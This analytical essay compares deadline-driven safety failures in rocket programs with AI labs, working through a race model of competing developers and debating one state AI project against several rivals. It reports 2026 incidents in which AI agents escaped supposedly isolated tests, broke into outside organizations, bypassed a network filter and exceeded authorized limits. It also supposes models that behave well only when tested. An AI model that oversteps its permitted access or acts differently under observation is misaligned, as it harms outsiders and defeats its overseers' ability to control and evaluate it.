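An AI laboratory can cut safety in all the ways that rocket programs did, without new technology or unusual malice. If it has promised a model by June, it can give outside testers one week instead of four, or let its staff use the model while the tests are still running. Its managers can ask a worried researcher to prove that the model is dangerous, and she may keep quiet because her evidence is incomplete.

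But AI has no launch day, because engineers train a model for months, test it inside the company, release it to some customers and keep changing it afterwards. This should reduce the pressure, since a laboratory can miss a date by a week without draining a missile, and it can release a model with its riskiest functions switched off. On the other hand, a launch requires somebody to approve it at a particular moment, and everyone with an objection knows when that moment is. If people use a model inside a laboratory long before its formal release, the review may come after the dangerous step.

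Failures may also be harder to see in AI. When hot gas got past a seal on a Shuttle booster, it left soot that engineers could photograph. A model that has written subtly insecure software, or that behaves well only when it is being tested, may leave no comparable evidence. The people in charge could then mistake the absence of visible problems for success, as Apollo's managers did after six uneventful hours of filling Spacecraft 012 with oxygen. Delay would also be less useful, because extra months help people find a fault only if they can recognize it.

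Rocket engineers had very few flights to learn from, but software is easy to copy, so AI testers can run the same model thousands of times. About 3,000 runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. NASA would have needed more than a century to fly the Shuttle that many times, even at the 24 flights a year it had promised. The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Copying also spreads a fault to every user of the model, a common-cause failure on a very large scale.

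AI also has weaker test standards. Before the *Challenger* launch, Allan McDonald could at least point to the booster motor's 40°F limit. AI researchers have far fewer agreed limits like this, and without one, the outcome depends more on which side has to prove its case.

These differences have mixed implications for safety. An AI laboratory facing a deadline has easier ways to delay than a launch crew had, and it can run far more tests. But its testers may be less sure what counts as passing, and a failure is less likely to force anyone to stop.

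### Would the damage be harder to reverse?

The rocket accidents were terrible but local. The worst killed about 92 people, and even the longest halt, after *Challenger*, lasted only 32 months. A critic could reasonably say that AI accidents should be easier to reverse than a missile explosion, because a company can withdraw a faulty model in minutes.

That is true as long as the company controls every copy and the model has not yet done anything permanent. If someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, no later order can recall it. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done on other people's computers. Whether the damage is temporary or lasting may therefore depend on security and on how much freedom the model had to act.

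Some researchers fear much worse, including AI systems that people permanently lose control of. The history of rockets is no guide to how likely that is. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe needs separate arguments, and readers can reject those arguments and still accept what the rocket programs suggest about deadlines.

Hidden or delayed damage would also weaken a leader's selfish reasons for caution. Launching *Challenger* in the cold was a bad decision even for someone who cared only about the launch rate, because an accident was certain to ground the fleet. If an AI failure goes unnoticed, or harms outsiders without stopping the program, a leader who cares only about speed may gain from taking the risk.

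### A model of the race

Rivalry can make people take risks even when they know the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe this with a simple mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu). If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
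2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

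If two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. If only one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and has a 53.6 percent chance of a safe win. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety.

They stop at *s* = 0.5, where each has a 25 percent chance of a safe win and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Neither can improve its chance alone, since lowering its safety to 0.4 would give it a 23.8 percent chance, and raising it to 0.6 would give it 24.3 percent. Both would have been better off staying at complete safety.

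The general formula follows from the same trade-off. Suppose there are *n* teams. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team was going to win anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

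| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

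More surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But when enmity between teams is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Cold War governments were less well calibrated than the teams in the model. Korolev hurried to launch a satellite partly because he feared a secret American attempt, which never happened. Ignorance of a rival's plans can therefore speed up a race when people assume the worst, a possibility the model leaves out.

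The model also assumes that safety always reduces speed, that only the winner's choices matter, and that every disaster is equally total. In an online discussion of the model, *AI arms race*, one commenter argues that developers need some safety just to make a useful product, and asks what adding a government regulator would do. Including either in the model could lower the risk it predicts.

The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is choosing. Apollo 1's managers had not recognized the danger of fire, and the managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not think the risk was anywhere near 13 percent. The model explains why a team might knowingly cut safety, but it doesn't cover teams that overlook a hazard, which can happen even without a rival.

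### What companies did in 2026

AI companies hurry without a government telling them to, so a fair comparison has to include what state direction would add. Their behavior in 2026 is encouraging in some ways, because both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The testers had supposedly isolated the agents, according to an August report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. This resembles the Apollo 1 countdown rehearsal, where the people in charge also treated a dangerous test as safe. Axios reported in August that OpenAI afterwards paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

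Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

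All these training pauses came after something had gone wrong, and several break-ins had already affected outsiders. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of prevention. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had canceled the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted before the public could use the model, but only after it had learned what to look for from a summer of incidents.

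A state program could have done the same. NASA took twenty months to rebuild Apollo after the fire, much longer than any of these company pauses, and in 2024 it sent Starliner home without its crew before anyone was hurt. Neither the profit motive nor government control alone seems to determine how cautious a program is.

State direction mainly changes who can refuse a delay. OpenAI's managers could shelve a model without asking a president, but the head of a state project might have to explain to one why a promised date had slipped. A secret program would also face fewer questions from outsiders, as the Soviet leadership did after the R-16 explosion. However, a government can order every developer in the country to stop, whereas OpenAI can't make Anthropic pause, so if it stops alone, its competitors may keep going.

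### One state project or several rivals

The argument for a single state-backed AI project is that if rivalry makes teams cut safety, removing the rivals should let the remaining team be careful. In the race model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues say that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and suggest joint projects as one way to reduce enmity between nations.

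The N1 gives this argument some support, since Korolev might have found it easier to ask for a test stand if he had faced no rivals at home.

But countries with one project each could still race one another. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think that merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing among Western companies, but they are unsure how it would affect the race between the United States and China. Pooling computers might give the West a longer lead and more time for safety, but the loss of competition at home might slow it down, and China might respond by trying harder. They tentatively oppose centralizing, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power.

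In the race model, five companies with an enmity of only 0.3, with µ = 1 and nobody's capability known, face a 33 percent risk of disaster. If governments merge them into two national projects and enmity stays at 0.3, the risk falls to zero. If enmity rises to 1 because each government fears the other's army, the risk rises to 50 percent. These numbers are not forecasts, but they suggest that a merger could easily do more harm than good if it turns a commercial contest into a military one.

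In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a government would race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only if it expected a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed the same thing would have a reason to go to war before it fell too far behind. They think both countries would prefer restraint to a race if each could trust the other to hold back. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *AI race* similarly warns that a race between governments rather than companies could make a war between great powers more likely.

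In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a large American AI project would provoke sabotage. They argue that it would be hard to hide and that China would have strong reasons to disrupt it, with cyberattacks or perhaps even strikes on data centers. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter every country from trying to dominate the others. If it does, countries might race less. But if a government thinks it can finish before anyone stops it, the threat gives it a reason to hurry and keep its work secret.

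Neither side in the space race sabotaged the other's Moon program, so the race offers no real precedent for such attacks. It does support the fear of provoking a faster race, since the launch of one small scientific satellite sped up Polaris by years.

The later American programs also give a reason to doubt that removing rivals would be enough to make a project safe. By 1986 the Shuttle had no serious competitor for NASA's crewed flights, but NASA still flew too often with a joint it knew was faulty. The Starliner crew, by contrast, could come home in another company's spacecraft. A government with only one AI project would have no domestic rival, but it would also have no alternative when its own engineers said the project was unsafe.
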